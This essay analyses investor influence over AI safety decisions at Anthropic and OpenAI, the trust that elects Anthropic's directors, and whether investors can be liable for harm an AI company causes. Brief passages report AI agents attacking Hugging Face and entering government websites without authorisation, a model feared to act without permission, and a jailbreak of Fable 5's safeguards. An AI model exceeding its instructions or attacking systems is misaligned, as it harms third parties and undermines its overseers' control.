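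There is also a case for letting investors overrule the trust. The trustees elect their successors, and if they became careless or impossible to work with, the founders might not act because weak trustees suited them. Investors wouldn't have that reason to keep them. A very high voting threshold would make it hard for a few impatient funds to abolish the trust, since they would have to persuade shareholders with different interests.

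A justified delay could cost shareholders the same $75 billion as a foolish one. Investors would be most tempted to use an override when caution was expensive, which could include times when the danger was greatest. A threshold high enough to prevent that might also prevent them from removing bad trustees. An override limited to misconduct or long vacancies would be safer than one investors could use after any unpopular decision.

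Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the trust acquiring the Class T stock. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But directors have a lot of freedom to decide what benefits humanity, and the new owner would choose most of them.

### Do the trustees know enough?

The trust is meant to have five members with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, is a national security expert. Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined that October.

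None of these four is known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members don't need to test models themselves, because their main power is to choose directors. Bernanke has seen confident experts misjudge a dangerous system, and Stubbs has spent his career weighing experimental evidence. Still, the trustees might not know which questions to ask if Anthropic's managers told them that an alarming test result was harmless.

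The trustees also have to hear about the result first. The trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, and the trustees can learn a good deal if the company asks for advice early. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Selling access to a model over the internet might not count as a transfer.

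Otherwise the trustees rely on what the directors they elected tell them. In late October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's experience at a drug company should help, since drug companies have to show that their products are safe before selling them. But both men rely on Anthropic's staff to explain its models. A warning from the safety team might have to get past a manager and then a director before it reached a trustee. At OpenAI, two directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and they were one step closer to the company than Anthropic's trustees are.

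The trustees' independence is better established than their expertise. According to Anthropic (2026), they are separate from its management and investors and own no Anthropic shares, so launching a model early wouldn't make them richer. They serve one-year terms and choose future trustees, so shareholders can't vote out a trustee they disagree with.

The trustees can still face pressure even though they own no shares. In Weiss's bargaining model, even someone who cares only about society may release an unsafe product to keep a useful company alive. Similarly, trustees who believed Anthropic was more careful than its rivals might accept a risk to keep it from falling behind.

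The trust is also a party to a voting agreement that Anthropic hadn't published by early October. loops notes that this agreement could require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it did, investors or founders might influence who fills seats that the trustees appear to control.

### Has the trust used its power?

The trust's known decisions are its elections of directors to the seats it fills, and even these aren't always easy to confirm. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't say who had chosen him, and loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust.

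There is no public account of the trust dismissing a director or telling one to hold back a model. The trustees may never have disagreed with Anthropic enough to do either, or they may have settled disagreements privately. Directors might also behave more carefully because they know the trust can dismiss them, which would leave no record. But the trust went months without replacing Kreps, and this counts against it because filling seats is its main job and it had to fill that one to keep its majority.

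Anthropic has sometimes given up commercial opportunities. The Straits Times reported that the company told investors it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. This doesn't show whether the trustees had any part in the decision, since the founders could have made the same choice without a trust.

### What changed when the shares began trading

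When a venture-backed company goes public, its preferred stock normally converts into common stock. Investors lose their liquidation preference, the vetoes attached to their preferred shares, and their usual contractual rights to information. None of Anthropic's five classes of common stock reserves a board seat for its venture investors. A fund that holds Class A shares has the same vote per share as someone who buys Class A shares on the public market.

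In return, investors can sell their shares. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company must wait up to 365 days. The Tech Portal reports, however, that holders could sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier. Once the waiting period ends, a venture fund that dislikes a delay can sell without arguing with the board, and if many investors do so, the share price falls.

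A lower share price hurts a company most when it urgently needs to sell more shares, and Anthropic doesn't. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing then raised about $79 billion, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. The total is roughly $237 billion, compared with $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months. If investors refused to buy new shares because of a safety delay, Anthropic could afford to wait for them to change their minds.

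The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, its cloud contracts require it to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, even if it doesn't use the computers. At the rate of payment for the next twelve months, Anthropic would owe about $17 billion during a three-month delay, roughly as much as its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

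Existing models would keep earning money during the delay, so Anthropic wouldn't have to cover all of that from its savings. But these contracts give its managers a reason to launch the next model on time, whatever shareholders think. Google's owner Alphabet, Microsoft, and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC also took part in the private sale. Their Class N shares may carry no votes, but Anthropic can't train its models without what these companies sell.

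The share price will affect employees too. Those who aren't founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading. If an engineer owns $5 million of shares and a delay lowers the price by 20 percent, she can see her $1 million loss that afternoon, whereas before the listing she might not have found out until the next funding round. Some engineers will accept the loss because they joined Anthropic for its mission, but others may begin to resent the safety team. The founders would need to keep the support of both groups to use the override.

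Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic wouldn't bend to "business or political pressure" and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Class F makes it easier for him to keep that promise, because shareholders who dislike a delay can't vote him off the board.

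A voting majority doesn't protect a founder from competitive pressure. Even with 50.1 percent of the votes behind him, he could rush a model because he feared what OpenAI would release next month. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own development. He also thinks Anthropic is unwilling to slow work at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too.

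Investors would gain voting power once Class F disappeared, because Class A shareholders could then elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used to resist hostile takeovers. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares would have to wait for those three seats to come up for election, and the trust would still choose the other four directors.

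## Have investors ever stopped or hastened a risky AI deployment?

Investors probably helped to stop OpenAI's plan for an erotic chatbot, but employees and advisers also objected, and OpenAI was dropping other products at the same time. In June 2026 a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, contributed to the American government's decision to force a new model offline, though Amazon could have given that warning without owning shares. No public case shows as clearly that investors hastened a dangerous release, but outsiders would find such pressure hard to detect.

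### A test for investor influence

Investors influenced a decision if they knew about a risk and made a request, and the company acted differently because of that request. The request could be for more caution or less, and it could be a condition of their investment.

Suppose an investor in Tarnbeck, the fictional AI company, learns that a new model can break into corporate networks. The investor asks the chief executive to delay the launch by three months, and she does. That doesn't show that the investor caused the delay, because her safety team may have persuaded her the day before. We would need some evidence of what she would have done without the investor's request, such as an email from the previous week ordering the launch to go ahead.

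The test makes it harder to prove that investors hastened a release than that they restrained one. An investor who asks for caution usually has a particular danger in mind, but one who wants speed may ask only for a launch by 1 September and never find out whether the model is safe. Tarnbeck might skip its safety tests to meet that date, but the case would fail the first part of the test because the investor didn't know about the risk. So investors could be encouraging dangerous launches by demanding growth, even if no case passes the test.

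### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which summarises a Financial Times report, investors saw a poor balance of risk and reward. OpenAI's age checks mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the system had checked all of them, it would have let in about 12 million. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over the death of a user who had allegedly become deeply attached to the chatbot.

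It's less certain that investors made a request, because unnamed people described the investors' concerns but no specific demand. Still, telling a chief executive that a product isn't worth the risk comes close to asking him to drop it.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI shelved its erotic chatbot because of investors. Employees doubted that the product fitted the company's mission, and OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed it. OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid sexual conversations, which made them difficult to retrain. OpenAI said it wanted to research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

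OpenAI might have dropped adult mode even if no investor had complained, because it was cutting back on side projects. Sriram of Reuters linked the decision to OpenAI's wish to focus on its core products, and OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, the same week.

The order of events is some evidence that investors influenced the decision. The advisers had already objected, so their opposition wasn't enough by itself. The investors' doubts may have made the difference, as may the employees' objections or the new focus on core products. But the news articles all rely on the same Financial Times report for the investors' role, so they count as one source. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the product but didn't confirm that investors played a part.

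It was also easy for investors to be cautious in this case. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that they saw little upside for the business. Broughman and Wansley expect venture investors to accept danger for a chance of enormous growth, which adult mode didn't offer. The same investors might react very differently to a dangerous model that could double OpenAI's revenue.

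### Grok's images and Anthropic's pause pledge

In January 2026 xAI raised a large funding round during the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok. The investors almost certainly knew about the scandal, though some may have committed their money before it began. They would have been trying to restrain xAI if they had made the money conditional on better safeguards, or encouraging it if they had asked it to keep the image tools to attract users. Without evidence of either, the round shows only that the scandal didn't stop xAI from raising money.

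The next month, Anthropic removed its pledge to unilaterally pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Investors stood to gain, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals. But the founders stood to gain for the same reason, and they might have removed the pledge even if every investor had wanted to keep it.

The industry was still worried about the same problem that summer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading AI developers were coming to agree that they might soon need to slow down, but no company could do so alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. A message from an investor asking for the change before Anthropic made it would be much better evidence of influence than the fact that the change suited investors.

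### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would have barred the military's suppliers from using Claude in at least some of their work.

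This dispute is the closest thing to a test of whether investors could push an AI company into a riskier deployment. Investors cared about the result because they feared that the label would drive away many of Anthropic's business customers. Those customers supplied about 80 percent of the company's revenue, which was running at about $19 billion a year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards*.

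Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other large investors. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. They said they supported the company but wanted a settlement. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person told Reuters that it was "an ego and diplomacy problem".

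Investors could want a settlement without asking Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Some thought Amodei couldn't give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. If they were right, the employees' leverage protected the restrictions even from investors who would have preferred a compromise.

Investors didn't get the settlement they had asked for. The government applied the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court. In October the company asked the full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Investors may still have softened the way Amodei talked to officials, since he told them the company would keep looking for a solution.

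Anthropic's investors also said very little in public. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. One investor said Anthropic had asked them to stay quiet, and another feared making things worse, so their silence may not reflect a lack of support. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did object to the label, in a letter that didn't name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026).

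### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a version of Mythos, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had considered it too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found a way around them (a jailbreak) and promptly told Anthropic.

On 11 June Jassy mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline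 that evening.

This is the clearest evidence that an investor helped stop an AI deployment, but it meets only part of the test. Amazon knew about the danger, and its warning helped start the events that led to the order. However, the reports don't show that Amazon asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, or that Jassy expected the government to do so. Anthropic acted because of a legal order that threatened criminal penalties, not because of pressure from a shareholder.

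The government also had other reasons to act. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. The National Security Agency had been pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access. We can't tell whether the government would have acted without Jassy's call.

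Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but had no votes and no board seat. Its researchers found the flaw without them, by testing a product already on sale. A venture fund that learned of a similar flaw from confidential company documents would usually have agreed not to disclose it. The fund would also be less likely to have researchers who could find the flaw, or a chief executive already in contact with the White House.

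An investor can also be wrong about a danger. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could do the same thing with other models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders would ask. If she was right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders for little benefit. By 18 June, Anthropic and the government were reportedly working on a deal to bring the models back.

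### Who decided on the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security incidents and warnings from its own researchers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said on a podcast that the company had stopped training the model involved, Semafor reported. He called the attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally".

Employees were pressing for a slower pace at the same time. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that more than a thousand people at those companies signed a letter calling for the option to "buy time to address emerging risks". Amodei signed it, and Anthropic paused some of its own work that year.

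On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

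Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried about what it might do without permission.

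Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, and OpenAI's managers announced the delay. The nonprofit's safety committee could also have halted the release, but OpenAI didn't publicly credit the committee or investors with the decision. Investors might have supported or opposed the delay in private.

Officials played a less obvious part in OpenAI's pause. Altman had discussed the need for a slower pace with the White House in July, and he and other AI executives had further meetings there. But President Trump rejected a significant slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. OpenAI therefore faced some political pressure to prevent another incident, but it can't have paused just to please the president.

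The pauses are evidence against the strongest claims about investors' power. OpenAI wouldn't have stopped its most advanced training runs if investors always demanded speed and always got it. But a short pause may cost shareholders little when a company has other models to sell, and OpenAI had just begun a limited release of GPT-6 Astra. Investors might resist a year-long pause much more strongly.

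### Altman's decision not to list OpenAI

In September Altman also ruled out a stock-market listing that year. He said it would be inappropriate while concern about the safety of advanced AI was growing, according to the Romanian news site StartupCafe.ro, which cited CNBC. A month earlier OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees the company might list in 2027, or sooner if business stayed strong.

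This decision concerned OpenAI's direction. A fund nearing the end of its ten-year term might have wanted the company to go ahead with the listing. But shareholders who thought OpenAI wasn't ready, or who doubted in April that Altman was the right person to lead it through a listing, might have been glad to wait. So Altman's decision doesn't show that he defied his investors.

It also isn't clear how much safety influenced Altman's decision to wait. Anthropic called for a slower pace that same month and listed two months later. Altman may have been more worried about safety, or he may have had commercial reasons that he preferred not to discuss.

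### The cases compared

In the table, "none known" means that there is no confirmed request, not that investors never made one.

| Case | Investors' rights | What investors asked for | What happened | Evidence that investors changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adult mode | A limited vote on removing directors | Raised concerns, but no specific demand reported | OpenAI shelved it | Moderate that they contributed, weak that they decided it |
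| xAI's funding round | Little power to outvote Musk, who controlled xAI | None known | xAI raised the money | None |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | One board seat; no votes for Google or Amazon | None known | Anthropic removed the pledge | None |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | The same | A settlement | Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court | Good evidence that they didn't |
| Fable 5 | No votes or board seat for Amazon | Amazon reported a flaw, but no known request to withdraw the model | The government forced it offline | Good that Amazon's warning contributed, none that its shares mattered |
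| OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra | A limited vote on removing directors | None known | OpenAI paused training and delayed the model | None; incidents and researchers explain more |
| OpenAI's listing | The same | None known | Altman ruled it out for 2026 | None |

### What investors said about a slowdown

Investors had a lot of money at stake when Amodei called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier." OpenAI and Anthropic had received more than 60 percent of the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

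The leaders of two big strategic investors disagreed publicly about slowing AI development. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed Amodei's approach and called for "deliberate pacing". He also argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control AI, a position that suits Microsoft's business of selling other companies access to many different models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sided with Trump. When the president told a conference by phone that a slowdown would help China, Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so it could lose money if those companies trained fewer models.

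Venture investors were mostly sceptical or noncommittal. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump adviser on AI, said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous, but accused them of using the danger to get rules that favoured them. Cathie Wood shared his doubts. Vinod Khosla, whose firm invests in OpenAI, was noncommittal, acknowledging that AI could be used for good or harm.

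Khosla had been blunter in 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He blamed "misplaced concern about existential risk" for holding back AI's benefits (Khosla, in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*). Venture investors already disagreed with one another. General Catalyst and other firms had set up a group that published guidelines for responsible AI, and Marc Andreessen answered its pledge with "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023).

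Some investors had financial reasons to like parts of the plan. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Gavin Baker thought they could limit those companies' future liability. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. An investor who agreed might welcome a slowdown because it saved money, regardless of its effect on safety.

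A fund that owns shares in rival AI companies could also gain from a joint slowdown. If a delay at OpenAI moved $2 billion of profit to Anthropic, an investor that owned 1 percent of each company would lose $20 million on OpenAI and gain $20 million on Anthropic. It wouldn't have OpenAI's reason to fear that a rival might launch first. But Microsoft and Nvidia have each bought shares in both companies, and their leaders still disagreed, so an investor's other products may matter more than its shares in rivals.

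Stock-market investors sold several large AI stocks after Amodei's comments, and the shares fell by 4 to 8 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thought the fall was excessive because competition would prevent any substantial slowdown. He compared the proposal to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200.

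Two months later, investors still bought enough shares to make Anthropic's listing a record. They may have liked its caution, or agreed with Munster that the company wouldn't slow down much.

Investors also funded faster progress. Earlier in 2026, they put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence and $50 million into Inherent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Both startups were trying to build AI that improves itself, the kind Pachocki was worried about. The investments came before the September debate, so they weren't a reply to Amodei, but they probably affected the pace of research more than a post on social media did.

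### What outsiders can't see

An investor can influence a safety decision in a private conversation that leaves no record, and most AI companies' dealings with their investors never come up in court. Microsoft's objections to possible OpenAI directors in 2023 did become public, because Elon Musk sued both companies and his lawyers obtained the text messages.

Finding no report that investors influenced a release should change our minds only a little. If we think there is a 40 percent chance that they affected it, and that journalists would find out about one such case in five, the lack of a report lowers that chance only to about 35 percent. If journalists would find out about four cases in five, it lowers the chance to about 12 percent. For private advice, the rate is probably closer to one in five.

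The reports that do appear overrepresent conflicts, because people have more reason to talk to a journalist during a quarrel. Suppose investors in AI companies make 100 requests about safety, and the companies quietly agree to 80 and refuse 20. If 5 percent of the agreements and half of the refusals leak, the public hears about 4 successful requests and 10 failed ones. Investors would seem to fail most of the time even though they usually succeeded. The Pentagon dispute reached the newspapers partly because Anthropic and the government were fighting in public. If an investor talked a founder out of a reckless launch, or into one, there would be no such fight to attract attention.

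Companies may also act on what they expect investors to want. After the trouble over adult mode, an OpenAI manager might drop an idea for a similar product before mentioning it to anyone. Investors would then have prevented a risky product without knowing about the idea, and the case would fail every part of the test. Fear of how investors would react to a delay could also hasten a launch without leaving any evidence.

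## Can investors be held liable for harm an AI company causes?

Investors can usually lose only the money they put in. Owning shares doesn't make an investor liable for a company's debts, so people injured by an AI company generally can't collect from its investors. But they can sue an investor for its own part in the harm. Directors appointed by investors have a duty to watch for serious dangers, but they owe it to the company and its shareholders, not to the people a model might hurt.

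### The company, the fund and the director

Suppose a venture fund pays $100 million for 5 percent of Tarnbeck, the fictional AI company, and one of the fund's partners joins the board. Criminals then use Tarnbeck's model to shut down hospitals, causing $10 billion of harm. A court holds Tarnbeck responsible for all of it, but the company has only $2 billion.

Tarnbeck pays the $2 billion and goes bankrupt. The fund's shares become worthless, so it loses its $100 million. Limited liability protects the rest of the fund's money, and the victims never receive the other $8 billion. The pension funds and endowments that invested in the fund have similar protection. The partner on the board owes nothing as a shareholder, because the fund owned the shares, but someone could still sue him over what he did as a director.

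When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the venture firms Paradigm and Sequoia lost $278 million and $214 million respectively, Clark reports in *FTX's VC Backers That Lost the Most*. These losses were the value of their stakes and included none of FTX's debts to its customers.

The victims may not even get all of Tarnbeck's $2 billion. If a bank has lent the company $1.5 billion secured on its chips, the bank gets paid first and the victims share the remaining $500 million with the other creditors. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) points out that this priority gives owners of dangerous businesses a reason to borrow instead of investing more of their own money.

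Limited liability also makes some worthwhile precautions unprofitable. Suppose a $50 million safety test would cut the chance of the hospital attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, preventing $100 million of harm on average. Tarnbeck's shareholders can't lose more than the company's $2 billion, so the test would save them only $20 million on average, and they would rather skip it.

Investors may also get their money out before anyone discovers the harm. Hansmann and Kraakman note that companies can dissolve long before their victims are able to sue, and Delaware generally allows only three years for claims after a company dissolves. Weiss describes another way for AI startups to repay investors, in which a large technology company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology, and the startup passes the fees on to its investors. Character.AI, which makes chatbots, reportedly struck such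 a deal with Google. If Tarnbeck made such a deal in June and a flaw in an old model caused an accident in December, the victims might be suing a company with few assets. They could try to recover the payments to investors, but would usually have to show that Tarnbeck was insolvent at the time or meant to cheat its creditors.

### When can victims sue an investor directly?

Courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil", which means making shareholders pay a company's debts. This usually requires some abuse, such as owners mixing the company's money with their own or emptying its accounts to avoid paying creditors. Millon's *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* argues that limited liability shouldn't protect shareholders who behave opportunistically towards outsiders.

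This rule poses little risk to a fund that owns 5 percent of Tarnbeck, but more to a venture firm that dominates a company. Fan and Nguyen cite a case in which the venture firm NEA held more than 65 percent of a startup's stock and controlled its board. Even that much control wouldn't make an investor liable without some misuse of the company.

A director is also liable for a wrong in which he personally takes part. If the fund's partner told hospitals that Tarnbeck's model was safe when he knew it wasn't, they could sue him for deceiving them. Sitting on the board isn't enough to make him liable. It's less clear whether voting to launch the model would be enough, and the answer would probably depend on what he knew about the danger.

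An investor can also be liable for aiding and abetting someone else's wrong, which generally requires knowing about the wrong and giving substantial help. Buying shares two years before the wrong is unlikely to qualify as substantial help. But suppose a cloud firm had invested in Tarnbeck, and the firm's engineers learned that Tarnbeck was lying to hospitals. If the firm kept running Tarnbeck's model, the hospitals would have a much better case against the firm, because it supplied something the deception needed.

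Elon Musk made this kind of claim against Microsoft, but he sued too late, so the court never decided whether Microsoft's money and computers amounted to substantial help.

Control-person liability comes from American securities law. If Tarnbeck lied to people who bought its shares, they could sue both Tarnbeck and anyone who controlled it, although a controller can defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith or had no reason to know. The rule protects people who trade shares, so it wouldn't help a patient whose hospital lost power.

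### Juul, FTX and OpenAI

Juul sold high-nicotine e-cigarettes that became popular with teenagers. Its directors included two of its investors, the hotel billionaire Nicholas Pritzker and the venture capitalist Riaz Valani. North Carolina sued both men personally, along with Juul's founders and another director, Hoyoung Huh. *State v. Bowen* (2021), the North Carolina Department of Justice's complaint, accused them of overseeing the product's development, marketing and sale. California added claims against Pritzker, Valani and the founders to its own case against Juul, according to *CA Consent Judgment* (2023).

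North Carolina's claim rested on the directors' alleged conduct, not on the shares they or their funds owned. Such a case is still difficult to win. In January 2022, a federal judge dismissed product-liability claims against Pritzker, Valani and Huh in two class actions. Silva (2022) reports that the plaintiffs had cited no Louisiana or Mississippi law that allowed those claims against directors.

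Altria, a tobacco company that had bought a large stake in Juul, agreed in 2023 to pay $235 million to settle claims against it. Juul settled a class action for $255 million (Robbins Geller, *$255 Million Settlement with JUUL Approved by Court*, 2023). Altria's settlement shows that a large investor can end up paying substantial sums to users of a company's product, but it isn't a court ruling that Altria was liable.

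The lawsuits also led to a dispute among Juul's shareholders. Pritzker provided a $1.2 billion rescue that kept the company out of bankruptcy. Other shareholders then accused him of using its terms and timing to take hundreds of millions of dollars from Juul, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nick Pritzker Hit With New Lawsuit Over Juul Corporate Bailout* (2024). They also sued Valani, the founders and several other directors. A group of investment funds had already settled a similar case on undisclosed terms. At a hearing in the newer case, a Delaware judge seemed reluctant to set a precedent (Bloomberg Law's *Juul Faces Skeptical Delaware Judge in New Bailout Challenge* (2025)).

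FTX's customers also sued three of its investors, Sequoia, Paradigm and Thoma Bravo. The class action, which the law firm Robbins Geller (2023) filed in February 2023, alleged that the three firms had made misleading statements to attract customers to FTX and so raise the value of their own stakes. A later complaint, *In re FTX Cryptocurrency Exchange Collapse Litigation*, lists eight American venture firms as defendants.

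A ruling about the celebrities who advertised FTX suggests that such plaintiffs have to prove fraudulent intent or actual knowledge. In May 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against the celebrities, largely because the plaintiffs hadn't shown either (Bloomberg Law's *FTX-Linked Celebrities, Influencers Sidestep Most Claims* (2025)). He let some securities claims continue and allowed the plaintiffs to revise the others. A venture fund can't claim ignorance as easily as a celebrity can, because it normally examines a company before investing. But a fund that FTX deceived during that examination wouldn't have known about the fraud either.

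Plaintiffs have also sued an investor together with the AI company it backed. Weiss cites a case in which eight daily newspapers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of illegally using their articles to power chatbots. Their claim against Microsoft is for copyright infringement, which doesn't depend on whether Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. A cloud firm that invests in a startup and also sells its models or builds products with them can therefore face lawsuits that a venture fund with the same stake would avoid.

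### Should shareholders pay for the harm?

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed changing the basic rule to pro rata liability, under which each shareholder would owe part of any injury costs the company can't pay, in proportion to its ownership. The rule would cover people the company injures, but not lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves in their contracts.

| Rule | What the fund owes beyond its lost $100 million |
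|---|---|
| Limited liability | Nothing |
| Pro rata liability | $400 million, which is 5% of the unpaid $8 billion |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $8 billion, if the other shareholders can't pay |

Joint and several liability encourages victims to pursue the richest shareholder. That shareholder would have to monitor both the company's safety and the other shareholders' ability to pay their part of the damages. Hansmann and Kraakman prefer the pro rata rule, mainly because it would work better for companies with many shareholders.

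The pro rata rule would make the $50 million safety test worth paying for from the fund's point of view. The fund's 5 percent share of the cost is $2.5 million. Under limited liability, the test saves the fund $1 million on average, because it lowers the chance of losing $100 million by one percentage point. Under pro rata liability, the fund could lose $500 million in total, so the test would save it $5 million on average.

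Companies would probably also buy more insurance. Tarnbeck now has little reason to insure against the last $8 billion of a $10 billion accident, since its shareholders wouldn't have to pay it. Under the pro rata rule, they would want that cover, and an insurer could inspect Tarnbeck's safety tests before selling the policy. But Hansmann and Kraakman concede that some harm caused by large companies may be impossible to insure fully at any price. International Business Times Australia reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of an uninsurable catastrophic incident.

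The rule would be expensive to enforce at a company with many shareholders. LoPucki says in *Against Limited Liability* that it would take thousands of lawsuits. Victims could sue Tarnbeck's twenty investors fairly easily, but after the company listed on the stock market, they might have to pursue millions of people for small amounts. Another legal scholar, Janet Cooper Alexander, objected that states would struggle to apply the rule to shareholders elsewhere, though a federal law could avoid the problem. Hansmann and Kraakman answered her in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, presenting their case as a challenge to defenders of limited liability to justify the current rule.

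Investors would also try to avoid this liability. The fund could buy its Tarnbeck shares through a separate company that owned nothing else, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. Or it might pay out its profits and close before the accident. Businesses already do similar things under limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous-waste companies that put their risky activities into separate subsidiaries. They also cite a study that found many small firms entered hazardous industries mainly to avoid liability.

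Some investors would refuse to fund AI companies, or would demand more shares for the same money. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that if a company can't attract investors who accept the risk and can't buy insurance, society may be better off without it. This argument is persuasive for a company whose products mainly benefit paying customers, but weaker for one that might cure a disease, because most of the benefit would go to patients rather than shareholders.

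Schley thinks limited liability is a "phantom problem", and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. Hansmann and Kraakman's own article contains some evidence for this. The insurer Aetna had about 350,000 business policies in its standard market, and paid the full amount of cover on only about 100 claims a year. But victims often accept less than their losses when they know the company can't pay more, and this count misses those cases. The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence of how much damage a powerful new AI model could do.

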